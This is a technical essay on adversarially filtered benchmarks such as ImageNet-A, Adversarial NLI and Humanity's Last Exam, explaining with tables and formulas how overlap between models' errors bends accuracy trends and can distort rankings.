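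On the unfiltered shifts in the same study, the first models tested lost much less accuracy, and later models recovered it slowly. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network from 2016, drops by roughly 90 points on ImageNet-A, while the models that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 dropped by 11 to 14. Yet the ImageNet-A drop shrank quickly with later models. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift. That is right if "harder" means that the gap is difficult to close, but ImageNet-A was harder for every model that existed when Hendrycks and colleagues built it.

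### Convolutional networks one by one

Hendrycks and colleagues tested 24 convolutional networks. Nine are well-known older designs that are no more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. The team trained the ResNet-50 in the table from scratch, and it is separate from the two ResNet-50s used to filter the images.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | Images right, out of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
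| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1.12% | 84 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% | 86 |
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 133 |
| ResNet-34 | 1.87% | 140 |
| VGG-19 | 2.11% | 158 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 162 |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | 2.17% | 163 |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% | 197 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 2.95% | 221 |
| *Random guessing* | *0.5%* | *about 38* |

All nine models score above chance, though they appear to be at chance on a plot that runs up to 90%. SqueezeNet, the weakest, gets more than twice as many images right as guessing would.

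The networks rank differently in the table than on ordinary ImageNet. AlexNet, from 2012, gets about 57% on the standard test, compared with about 70% for ResNet-18, but it classifies 47 more ImageNet-A images correctly. VGG-16 is about four points behind ResNet-50 on the standard test but ahead of it on ImageNet-A.

Some of this reshuffling is noise. With 7,500 images, a score near 2% has a 95% margin of about ±0.3 points, so the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 (30 images) could easily be due to chance. The gap between AlexNet and ResNet-18 is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Standard accuracy still matters somewhat, since ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 finish in their usual order. But models that span 20 points on ImageNet span less than two points on the filtered set, and within that range the kind of network matters about as much as how good it is.

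One ResNet-50 variant, with an added branch that estimates the model's confidence, did worse than guessing. It classified 0.35% of the images correctly, or about 26 images. This is possible because the filter selected images that lead a ResNet-50 to a particular wrong class.

The other networks are mostly deeper or improved versions of ResNet. ResNeXt splits each layer's filters into parallel groups. Squeeze-and-Excitation scales each channel up or down based on the whole image. Res2Net replaces ResNet's building blocks with blocks that process several scales at once.

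| Design | 50 layers | 101 layers | 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2.17% | 4.72% | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt (32×4d) | 4.81% | 5.85% | not listed |
| ResNet with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17% | 8.55% | 9.35% |
| Res2Net (v1b) | 14.59% | 21.84% | 22.4% |

Scores increase along every row, and changing a network's design can raise accuracy much more than adding layers. Tripling ResNet's depth adds about 4 points, while swapping in Res2Net blocks at the same depth adds more than 12. A wider ResNeXt-101 reached 10.2%, and two sizes of the DPN network got 3.53% and 9.15%.

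A table like this doesn't, on its own, reliably show how much better one network is than another. Res2Net-152 classifies ten times as many ImageNet-A images correctly as ResNet-50, but that doesn't make it ten times as good at recognizing objects. Just above the knee, a small difference in standard accuracy produces a large ratio between accuracies on the filtered set.

### The same bend in 962 models

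Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) made a much larger plot in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, scoring 962 pretrained models on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A. The models came from public libraries and ranged from AlexNet to networks trained on billions of captioned web images.

The bend appeared again. Many models below 80% on ImageNet got almost nothing right on ImageNet-A, but above 80%, ImageNet-A accuracy rose rapidly toward ImageNet accuracy. Of the 962 models, 801 (83%) scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many of those are fairly recent, so ImageNet-A stayed hard for the typical downloadable model long after the strongest models were scoring well on it.

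Peychev and colleagues place the start of the climb near 80%, while ResNet-50 gets 76% on all 1,000 classes. The two figures are probably compatible, because the climb can start at ResNet-50 and still be hard to see until 80%. ResNet-152 falls between them, and its 6% on the filtered set looks like "almost 0" beside models that score 80% or more on all 1,000 classes. On a logit axis, though, its lead over ResNet-50 is as large as the step from 50% to 74%.

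This replication is not fully independent, because both studies include many of the same older networks, but the 2024 study extends the curve well past the models available in 2020. Peychev and colleagues also think parameter count is the main driver of the climb, although they didn't isolate its effect experimentally. Larger models have often been trained on more data too, so the two effects are hard to separate in a collection of downloaded models.

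They also sorted the errors by type. On ordinary ImageNet, their method could account for up to 95% of the best models' errors, such as confusing two similar species or naming a second object that the label left out. On ImageNet-A, it could account for only about half. The rest were outright failures, in which the predicted class had no evident connection to the image. Models with higher ImageNet-A accuracy made more understandable mistakes, with a smaller share of outright failures among their errors.

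### Image encoders from 2025

Since about 2021 the strongest vision models have usually been encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (its features). An encoder has no built-in set of classes, so researchers test it on ImageNet in one of two ways. In a zero-shot test, an encoder trained to match images with captions picks the class whose written name best fits the image. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder and train one linear layer on its features, using ImageNet's labeled training images.

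The zero-shot results come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the PE models, and the linear-probe results come from *DINOv3* (2025), whose encoder learns from images without labels or captions. Both papers are from Meta. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google encoders trained on captioned images, and Franca is an encoder trained on open data.

| Encoder | Test | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ImageNetV2 (1,000 classes) | ImageNet-A (200 classes) |
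|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, small | Zero-shot | 76.2% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2, small | Zero-shot | 78.2% | 71.4% | 55.0% |
| PE, small | Zero-shot | 78.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | Zero-shot | 83.1% | 77.4% | 84.3% |
| PE, medium | Zero-shot | 83.5% | 77.9% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, large | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| PE, large | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| Franca | Linear probe | 84.8% | 75.3% | 56.5% |
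| DINOv2 | Linear probe | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4% | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2, large | Linear probe | 89.1% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| PE, large | Linear probe | 89.3% | 81.6% | 89.0% |

From the smallest SigLIP to the largest PE, zero-shot accuracy rises 9 points on ImageNet, 11 on ImageNetV2 and more than 47 on ImageNet-A. The best zero-shot score on ImageNet-A, 92.6%, is above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their own graduate students. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, had already scored 90.2%.

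The accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has changed little since 2020, much as Taori and colleagues would have predicted. The best model in their 2020 study lost 7.5 points, and in linear probes from 2025, DINOv3 loses 7.0 and PE loses 7.7. Over the same years, ImageNet-A went from the hardest test in the collection to one on which the best models score higher than on ImageNetV2.

This slope isn't directly comparable with the 8 points of ImageNet-A accuracy per point of ImageNet accuracy that Taori and colleagues measured. The table gives ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes, while they used only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. The same improvement adds fewer points on those 200 classes, since even a ResNet-50 gets about 90% on them. The curve also has to flatten as ImageNet-A accuracy nears 100%. Zero-shot, the medium SigLIP 2 and the large PE are 2.3 points apart on ImageNet and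 8.3 points apart on ImageNet-A, a slope of less than 4.

### Do the best models now beat their own ImageNet score?

In the zero-shot test, the large PE model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and the large SigLIP 2 scores 5.5 points higher. In the linear probes, neither model scores higher on ImageNet-A, although PE comes within 0.3 points of its ImageNet accuracy.

It would be strange if photographs selected for being hard had become easier than ordinary ones, and the number of classes explains most of it. The zero-shot scores of the large PE model on six test sets fall into a neat pattern:

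| Test set | Classes | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1,000 | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 200 | 96.5% |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 88.2% |

The model scores higher than it does on ImageNet on all three sets with fewer classes (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet), but not on the two sets with 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet did not go through a ResNet-50 filter like ImageNet-A's, so filtering has little to do with the higher scores.

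A fair comparison would use ordinary images of the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A, and the large PE model's accuracy on those can be roughly estimated from ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 makes errors on 24% of images with 1,000 classes and on at most about 10% with the matched 200, so restricting the classes removes nearly 60% of its errors. If it removed the same share of PE's errors, PE's zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes would be about 94%, slightly above its 92.6% on ImageNet-A. With a linear probe, PE would get about 95% on ordinary images, compared with 89.0% on ImageNet-A. The true numbers could differ by a few points, because a strong model's remaining errors are of a different kind than ResNet-50's. The best encoders are probably still slightly less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs of the same things, but the gap has shrunk from 90 points to between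 one and seven.

ImageNet's labels also lower the 1,000-class score. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, and Peychev and colleagues attribute up to 60% of some models' errors to the missing labels. Graduate students kept such photographs out of ImageNet-A by hand.

Label habits may also explain why the two tests disagree. Moving from the zero-shot test to the linear probe raises PE's ImageNet score by 3.9 points and lowers its ImageNet-A score by 3.6. SigLIP 2 gains about 4 points on ImageNet and loses about 6 on ImageNet-A. The probe learns from ImageNet's own training images, so it can pick up which of several objects ImageNet tends to name, which doesn't help on photographs from elsewhere. That is a guess, and the two papers may have differed in smaller details such as image resolution. Whatever the cause, any statement that a model has closed the gap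 on ImageNet-A needs to include which test the researchers used.

Even above the knee, standard accuracy predicts ImageNet-A accuracy only loosely, because the curve is so steep that small differences between models have large effects. In the linear probes, two caption-trained encoders, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP, both score 87.9% on ImageNet but 74.5% and 81.6% on ImageNet-A. In the zero-shot test, the DFN encoder scores 0.8 points higher than the medium PE model on ImageNet but 9.4 points lower on ImageNet-A. Raising only the input resolution of EVA 18B, a very large encoder, from 224 to 336 pixels a side increased its ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points and its ImageNet-A accuracy by 1.6.

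### SWAG, Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam

Language benchmarks don't have an equivalent of the ImageNet-A plot. Seeing a knee in the curve requires scores from many models on both the filtered test and an unfiltered test of the same task, which provides the horizontal axis. Researchers usually have only a series of scores on the filtered test, ordered by date.

SWAG is the clearest example of a sudden rise. When Zellers and colleagues released it, the best model picked the right ending for 59% of the questions and a human expert for 85%. Two months later, BERT reached 86%, matching the expert and making about two thirds fewer errors than the previous best model. Taori and colleagues see the same phenomenon on ImageNet-A, and take SWAG as further evidence that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for a particular class of existing models.

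The comparison is reasonable, but it rests on only three scores. The small style classifiers used to filter SWAG ended up near chance on it, and the three scores fall in the order one would expect from a steep climb. The same systems were not scored on an unfiltered version of SWAG, so nobody can work out how much of BERT's 27-point jump would have appeared on a normal test. BERT was also a large improvement on many other language tasks that year.

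The flat stretch of the curve is also less certain in language than in images. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that models weaker than the one used for filtering often answer filtered language examples correctly. In one question-answering dataset, GPT-1, an earlier and weaker model than BERT, correctly answered some of the examples that BERT got wrong. ImageNet-A has a long flat stretch because nearly every weak image classifier fails along with ResNet-50. If weak models get different questions wrong than the reference model does, their accuracies will be scattered above its accuracy instead of forming a flat line beside it.

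This would be especially visible on Adversarial NLI. With three possible answers, random guessing gives 33%, so the first round's reference model, which scores zero, would be 33 points below chance. A weaker model that made different mistakes could easily score higher. Because the reference models changed from round to round, any bend could come at a different place in each, and averaging the three scores could blur them all.

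Among the language sets, Adversarial NLI would be the easiest to plot properly. SNLI and MNLI test the same task without filtering, so accuracy on either could be the horizontal axis.

On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that was not on the screening panel, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions in early 2025, compared with GPT-4o's 2.7% on the exam. This resembles the quick gains by newer models on ImageNet-A, but the two scores come from slightly different sets of questions. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores cover only the beginning of the rise.

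A knee would be hard to measure on this exam even with up-to-date scores. MMLU is the obvious unfiltered counterpart, but the leading models are so close to its ceiling that a plot would squeeze them into a few percentage points at the right-hand edge, and almost any improvement on the exam would look vertical. The tens of thousands of attempted questions that the model filter rejected would, in principle, be a better counterpart. Scoring new models on a sample of those questions and on the exam would give both axes, with the same experts writing on the same subjects.

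## Why filtering bends the trend

The bend is easiest to understand on a plot of each model's accuracy on the examples that survive filtering against its accuracy on the whole candidate pool. The shape of the curve then depends on how much each model's errors overlap with the reference model's.

### Splitting pool accuracy in two

Consider the simplest possible filter. The reference model classifies every example in the pool once, and the builders keep exactly the examples it gets wrong. Write a_r for the reference model's accuracy on the pool, so that a share 1 − a_r of the examples survives. Now take any other model, with accuracy a on the same pool. Let x be its accuracy on the examples the reference model gets right, and y its accuracy on the examples the reference model gets wrong. Its pool accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

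a = a_r·x + (1 − a_r)·y

The filter removes every example used to compute x, so the filtered accuracy equals y. If the reference model is right on 80% of the pool, the filtered score doesn't depend on how the other model did on that 80%.

For the reference model itself, x is 1 and y is 0. A model scores zero on its own errors whether it gets 99% or 40% of the pool right. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes this point about adversarially collected language tests. As long as a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero, and the same is true of a careful human annotator. Models that are similar enough to the reference model should also do very poorly, regardless of their ability.

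The formula shows what "similar enough" means. Solving it for y gives

y = (a − a_r·x) / (1 − a_r)

so pool accuracy doesn't settle the filtered score until x is known as well. Suppose the reference model gets 80 of 100 examples right and another model gets 85. The other model's 85 could include all 80 that the reference model solved, which leaves 5 among the 20 survivors, and a filtered accuracy of 25%. Or it could solve all 20 survivors and only 65 of the other 80, and score 100%. The two cases have the same pool accuracy.

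### Nested and independent errors

The low end of that range arises when errors are nested. Errors are nested if all models agree on which examples are harder, so that a better model solves everything a weaker one solves, plus some more. A model weaker than the reference model then solves none of the survivors. For a stronger model x is 1, and its whole advantage, a − a_r, consists of examples that the reference model missed. Hence

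y = max(0, (a − a_r) / (1 − a_r))

The trend has a knee at the reference model's pool accuracy, a_r. Filtered accuracy stays at zero up to that point and then rises in a straight line with slope 1/(1 − a_r). If the reference model scores 80%, the slope is 5, because every extra point of pool accuracy must come from the 20% of the pool that survived filtering.

At the opposite extreme, the other model's errors are independent of the reference model's. The other model is then equally likely to fail whether or not the reference model failed, so x and y both equal a. Filtering acts like drawing a random sample from the pool, and the trend does not bend. The model that scores 85% on the pool also scores 85% on the filtered set, compared with 25% if errors are nested.

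Nesting is the lower limit, but independence isn't quite the upper limit, since two models could also have complementary strengths. Because x cannot exceed 1, y cannot fall below the nested value. A model at 95% on this pool must score at least 75% on the filtered set, wherever its errors fall. Arithmetic therefore guarantees part of the steep climb at the top of a filtered trend, since any curve that starts near zero has to reach 100% by the time pool accuracy does. The flat stretch is not guaranteed, and appears only if weaker models fail where the reference model fails.

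### Errors that overlap in part

Real models fall between the two extremes, and the difficulty model that Recht and colleagues proposed for ImageNetV2 can describe these intermediate cases. In that model, a classifier gets an example right when the example's difficulty plus some normal noise is below the classifier's skill. Two classifiers share the difficulty but not the noise, so their sums are correlated. If the difficulty has variance σ² and the noise has variance 1, the correlation is ρ = σ²/(σ² + 1). Equal variances give ρ = 0.5, and ρ = 0.9 requires the difficulty variance to be nine times the noise variance.

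The case of two models that each get 50% of the pool right has an exact answer. Each model succeeds when its sum is below the average. Two normal variables with correlation ρ fall on opposite sides of their averages with probability 0.5 − arcsin(ρ)/π, and by symmetry this is also the chance that one model succeeds given that the other fails. So

y = 0.5 − arcsin(ρ)/π

| Correlation ρ | Filtered accuracy of an equally good model |
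|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

Filtered accuracy falls toward zero slowly as the overlap grows. Even at ρ = 0.99, a model as good as the reference model solves about 4.5% of the questions left after filtering, and ρ would have to reach about 0.998 to bring that down to 2%.

The same model can trace a whole curve for a reference model at 80%. The middle column below comes from numerical integration.

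| Accuracy on the pool | Independent errors | ρ = 0.9 | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 25% | 0% |
| 85% | 85% | 38% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 54% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 76% | 75% |

At ρ = 0.9 the trend still bends a lot, but it has no corner, even at the reference model's own accuracy. For each point of pool accuracy, filtered accuracy rises by about one point when pool accuracy is between 60% and 80%, and by more than four points when it is between 90% and 95%. A trend that stays flat and then turns sharply at the reference model's accuracy requires either a correlation very close to 1 or a stricter filter.

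### Stricter filters and the dragonflies

ImageNet-A's filter was stricter, since a single correct crop or a little confidence in the correct class was enough to remove an image. With nested errors, a strict filter is simple to describe. Suppose it keeps only the hardest share s of the pool, where s is smaller than the reference model's error rate. A model scores zero until it has solved everything outside that share, and then

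y = max(0, (a − (1 − s)) / s)

The knee moves to the right of the reference model's accuracy, and the slope becomes 1/s. The knee's shift might be one reason the climb in the plot of 962 models seemed to begin somewhat above ResNet-50's accuracy.

About 11% of the dragonfly photographs got past the two networks. If s is 0.11, filtered accuracy rises about 9 points for each point of pool accuracy. This slope can't be compared directly with the slope of at least 8 that Taori and colleagues measured, because their horizontal axis is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images, not on the pool. The comparison would require knowing how much a model's pool accuracy rises for each point of ImageNet accuracy, and nobody has published that.

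The dragonfly figure shows that the mechanism can produce a slope of the right size, but it doesn't confirm that the mechanism caused the observed slope. Dragonflies are one class out of 200, and a class in which 20% of the photographs survived would give a slope of 5. People also made the final selection by hand, and imperfectly nested errors would change the slope.

The difference in axes helps explain why the knee sits near ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet even though the filter ran on other photographs. If accuracy on the unfiltered downloads follows ImageNet accuracy along a line, as it does for most natural shifts, then models that beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet will also tend to beat it on the downloads. The filter bends the trend where models start to beat ResNet-50, and that point has the same position in the ranking on either axis. So the pool could have a straight trend and still yield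 a bent one after filtering.

### Dominance between image classifiers

The best evidence on whether image classifiers' errors are nested comes from work on why accuracy trends are usually straight. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compare pairs of models. For each pair, they look at the share of examples that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate model gets wrong, which they call the dominance probability. If it is zero, the more accurate model dominates the other, and their errors are nested in the sense used above.

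Across all pairs of 66 ImageNet models, every dominance probability was below 0.09, and about three quarters were below 0.05. The probabilities were smaller for pairs further apart in accuracy, so a model dominates a much weaker model more completely than a slightly weaker one.

These numbers convert directly into filtered accuracy. If the reference model is the better of the pair, the dominance probability is the share of the pool that the weaker model solves and the reference model doesn't, so

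y = dominance probability / (1 − a_r)

ResNet-50 gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong. With a dominance probability of 0.05, a weaker model would get 21% of those images right, and with 0.09 it would get 38%. An older paper gives a similar figure. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that two ImageNet classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image about 0.25 more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Two independent networks at 76% accuracy would match on 64% of images, so real ones match on about 89%. On the remaining 11% or so, each network is right about half the time, so each gets about 24% of the other's errors right. That is close to the 23% that ρ = 0.9 predicts for two models at 76%.

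So the errors of ordinary image classifiers are much closer to nested than to independent, but not close enough to produce a flat floor. A network comparable to ResNet-50 would probably score around 24% on the ImageNet validation images that ResNet-50 got wrong. A freshly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Most of the difference probably comes from the ten crops, the second network and the confidence limit, which removed the images that ResNet-50 only narrowly missed and that a similar network would be most likely to get right.

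Mania and Sra's main result is that dominance alone doesn't make a trend straight. They construct three perfectly nested models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% that score 50%, 90% and 90% after a shift. The two test sets must also be close, meaning that for any three models, the share of examples showing a given pattern of successes and failures, such as "only the best one is right", must not change too much between the sets. Examples that all three models get right, or all three get wrong, don't matter, because changing their share moves all three points up or down equally. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, every share that matters stayed between 0.69 and 1.38 times its old value, give or take less than one percentage point.

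A filter breaks this condition about as badly as possible. It reduces the probability of every pattern in which the reference model was right to zero and multiplies the probability of every other pattern by 1/(1 − a_r), which is 5 for a reference model at 80%. Suppose three nested models score 60%, 80% and 90% on the pool, and the one at 80% is the reference. Their filtered accuracies are 0%, 0% and 50%. A line from the weakest to the strongest predicts 33% for the middle model, which is 33 points too high. For a shift as mild as ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra's theorem limits that error to about 7 points. For the filter, the limit equals the 33-point error, so filtering nested models bends the trend as far as the theorem permits for a shift of that size.

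They also note that two straight pieces fit the ImageNet-A plot fairly well, but that two pieces also fit ImageNetV2 nearly as well as a probit line does (an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998). A good two-piece fit alone is therefore weak evidence of filtering. The large difference between the two slopes on ImageNet-A is stronger evidence.

Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared whole groups of networks instead of pairs. All of the convolutional networks studied classified 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and all of them got another 11.5% wrong, even after allowing for label errors. If errors were independent, five networks with 24% error each would all fail on the same image less than 0.1% of the time. For a network in that group with 24% error, nearly half of its errors are on images that every other network in the group also gets wrong. A test set filtered to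 keep only that network's errors would therefore contain a large block of images that no model of that generation could classify correctly.

People could tell "trivial" images from "impossible" ones 81.4% of the time. This fits the idea that difficulty is largely a property of the image, though people might also have learned to spot the kinds of image that confuse networks in particular.

### Errors compared image by image

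Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of shared errors that corrects for accuracy. It starts with the share of examples on which two decision makers are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Two very accurate models will match on most examples even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the match that chance would produce, c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is what remains, as a share of the most that could remain:

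κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two always succeed and fail together. For two models with the same accuracy a, some algebra turns it into filtered accuracy:

y = a·(1 − κ)

If two models both get 80% of the pool right and their consistency is 0.5, each scores 40% on the other's errors.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard ImageNet networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes, and photographs given the texture of another object. In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were, even though the networks were less accurate (on silhouettes, they averaged 54%, compared with 75% for people). A recurrent network called CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as a model of the primate visual system, made errors much like those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

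Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three kinds of image. By the formula, a set filtered against a network should then be hard for other networks but little harder than usual for people. That is roughly what happened with ImageNet-A, where the graduate students who chose the images estimated their own accuracy at about 90%. ImageNet-A isn't a clean test, because the students kept only images they found clear. The consistency experiments also used artificial images, on which networks may differ from people more than they do on photographs.

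### Errors shared between language models

Studies have compared language models on much larger question sets, though usually with a different measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. The rate was 60% on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the analysis allowed for company and architecture.

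This is good evidence that language models choose the same wrong options. But Kim and colleagues' figure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it isn't evidence about y, which depends on how often the second model fails when the first has failed. Two models could rarely fail on the same question and still choose the same wrong option whenever they did.

Models can share many errors without those errors being nested. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so for about five in six of the best model's errors, some less accurate model had the right answer. If the errors were strictly nested, every less accurate model would have missed those questions too.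 The other 14 models would get many of them right by guessing, so this shows only that the errors aren't strictly nested, not that they're independent. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that separates the two effects. For pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it collects several answers to each question from each model. Among the pairings of answers in which at least one is wrong, it then calculates the share in which both are wrong and identical. The share expected by chance is the product of two factors. The first, which is the one relevant to filtering, is the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. If J is this probability for two equally accurate models, each model's accuracy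 on the other's errors is y = (1 − J)/(1 + J). For example, two models that fail together in half of the cases where either fails would score 33% on each other's errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) criticizes error consistency for treating two different wrong answers as agreement. The paper's own measure, CAPA, compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer option, and corrects for accuracy as Geirhos and colleagues do. CAPA is better for judging whether two models are alike, but error consistency is better suited to predicting filtered accuracy, because a question stays in the test set when the reference model fails, whichever wrong answer it gives.

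Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and on BIG-Bench Hard. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the pattern. If more accurate models also tend to fail on the same questions, and not just in similar ways, then filtering against a strong model today should lower other strong models' accuracy more than similar filtering would have a few years ago, and the accuracy trend should bend more sharply.

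Adversarial NLI provides more direct evidence. In its later rounds, only one of a group of RoBERTa models had to fail on each example, yet Nie and colleagues report that the others scored well below the 33% expected from random guessing. They conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general, not quirks of a single trained network. The models differed only in their random starting points, so the result is weak evidence about how a different kind of model would do.

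Models' errors also overlap strongly in forecasting, although this is harder to connect to filtering. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But these are errors in stated probabilities, which overlap to some extent by construction. If two forecasters answer 50% to every question, their errors are perfectly correlated although neither knows anything. The 0.77 is therefore not equivalent to the ρ in the tables above.

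### Why the reference model scores above zero

According to the formula, the reference model scores exactly zero on its own errors, but in practice it often scores a few percent. This can happen even if the model hasn't improved, because some of the examples passed the filter by chance.

Suppose that the reference model would solve a given example with probability p if someone ran it again. For a language model that samples its answers, p is the share of samples that are correct. A trained image network usually gives the same answer to the same image every time, but training it again from a new random start gives a slightly different network, and p is then the share of training runs that solve the image. If the builders keep only examples on which the model has failed k times in a row, an example with probability p survives with probability (1 − p)^k. Survivors are solved again with probability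 p, so the expected accuracy on a retest is

E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over the pool.

Suppose the reference model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy questions and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones, so its accuracy on the full pool is 50%. Removing the questions it solves in a single run leaves, on average, 50 easy questions and 450 hard ones. On a retest, it solves about 45 of each, or 90 out of 500 (18%). Half of these correct answers come from the easy questions, though they make up only a tenth of the filtered set.

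If the builders require three failures, about 365 questions survive, nearly all of them hard, and the retest accuracy is 10%. Requiring more failures barely lowers it further, because the model still solves each hard question one time in ten. A retest score above zero therefore comes partly from easy questions on which the model had a bad run, which repeated runs remove quickly, and partly from hard questions that it sometimes gets right, which repeated runs remove very slowly.

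A retest is a special case of comparing two models. The second run acts as a model with the same accuracy as the reference model and errors that overlap strongly but not completely with the reference model's. At one extreme, the model's chance of answering correctly is 0 or 1 on every question, so both runs miss the same questions and the retest accuracy is zero. At the other, the chance is the same on every question, so the errors are independent and the retest accuracy equals the accuracy on the unfiltered pool, because the filter selected questions only by chance.

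Humanity's Last Exam shows this effect with real models. The four models on the main screening panel scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues point to noise in the models' answers and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions as reasons for scores above zero, and they warn that small changes close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

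About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options each, so a model that guessed at random on those and got everything else wrong would score at most 4.8% overall. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below that. Models that fail a screening question have often picked an attractive wrong option and would probably pick it again on a retest, so they can do worse than random guessing, much as the RoBERTa models did on Adversarial NLI.

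Some of the correct answers may also have come from changes in the procedure. GPT-4o judged the answers during the screening, but o3-mini judged them in the final evaluation. If GPT-4o had wrongly rejected a correct answer in an unusual format, the question would have passed the filter, and o3-mini might have marked the same answer as right. Reviewers also helped contributors refine questions after they had passed the screening, so the models used for screening may not have seen the final wording. Phan and colleagues don't say how much either change mattered.

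The o1 score is harder to attribute to noise. It is well above the guessing figure, even though o1 was on the panel and had therefore answered every exact-answer question incorrectly once. The model ran at a higher sampling temperature than the other three, which makes answers more varied and raises the retest score for the same reason as in the toy pool. But o1 was also the strongest of the four and probably solved many of the hard questions occasionally. Running each panel model several times on the same questions would separate the two explanations by showing how p is distributed among the surviving questions.

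Grok 2, from xAI, wasn't on the panel, so its score offers a small check on how much the models' failures overlap. If most of the panel's failures had been specific to individual models, a model of similar strength from outside the panel should have scored well above the panel models. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have been weaker than those models on this kind of question, which only a score on the unfiltered pool could settle.

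## Whether models can be ranked fairly on a filtered set

People mostly use test sets to find the best of several models. A filtered set can lead them to pick the wrong one even if every label in it is correct.

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 items in a pool of 1,000, and 100 of those failures are the same for both. Both models score 80% on the pool. Filtering against A leaves the 200 items that A missed, on which A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Filtering against B reverses the scores. The ranking on the filtered set therefore depends on which model the builders chose as the reference, even though the two are equally accurate on the full pool.

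Filtering can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the reference model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, and the filter keeps only the 200 it missed. A newer model solves 80 of those 200 (40%) but fails 120 of the other 800 (15%). Its total is 760, or 76%, so it is worse than the reference model at 80%. The newer model still wins on the filtered set, 40% to 0%, because the filter deleted all 120 items that only it failed.

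When neither model is the reference, the result depends on how much each one's errors overlap with the reference's. Suppose the reference scores 80% on the pool and two other models both score 85%. One solves 98% of the items the reference solved, and the other solves 95%. By the formula for splitting pool accuracy, they score 33% and 45% on the filtered set. The 3-point difference on items the reference solved becomes a 12-point gap between models with equal pool accuracy, because the filter multiplies it by a_r/(1 − a_r), which is 4 here. The filter can therefore easily produce a gap large enough to change a ranking, though how often it does so depends on how much real models differ in which items they miss.

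### Eighteen references on four datasets

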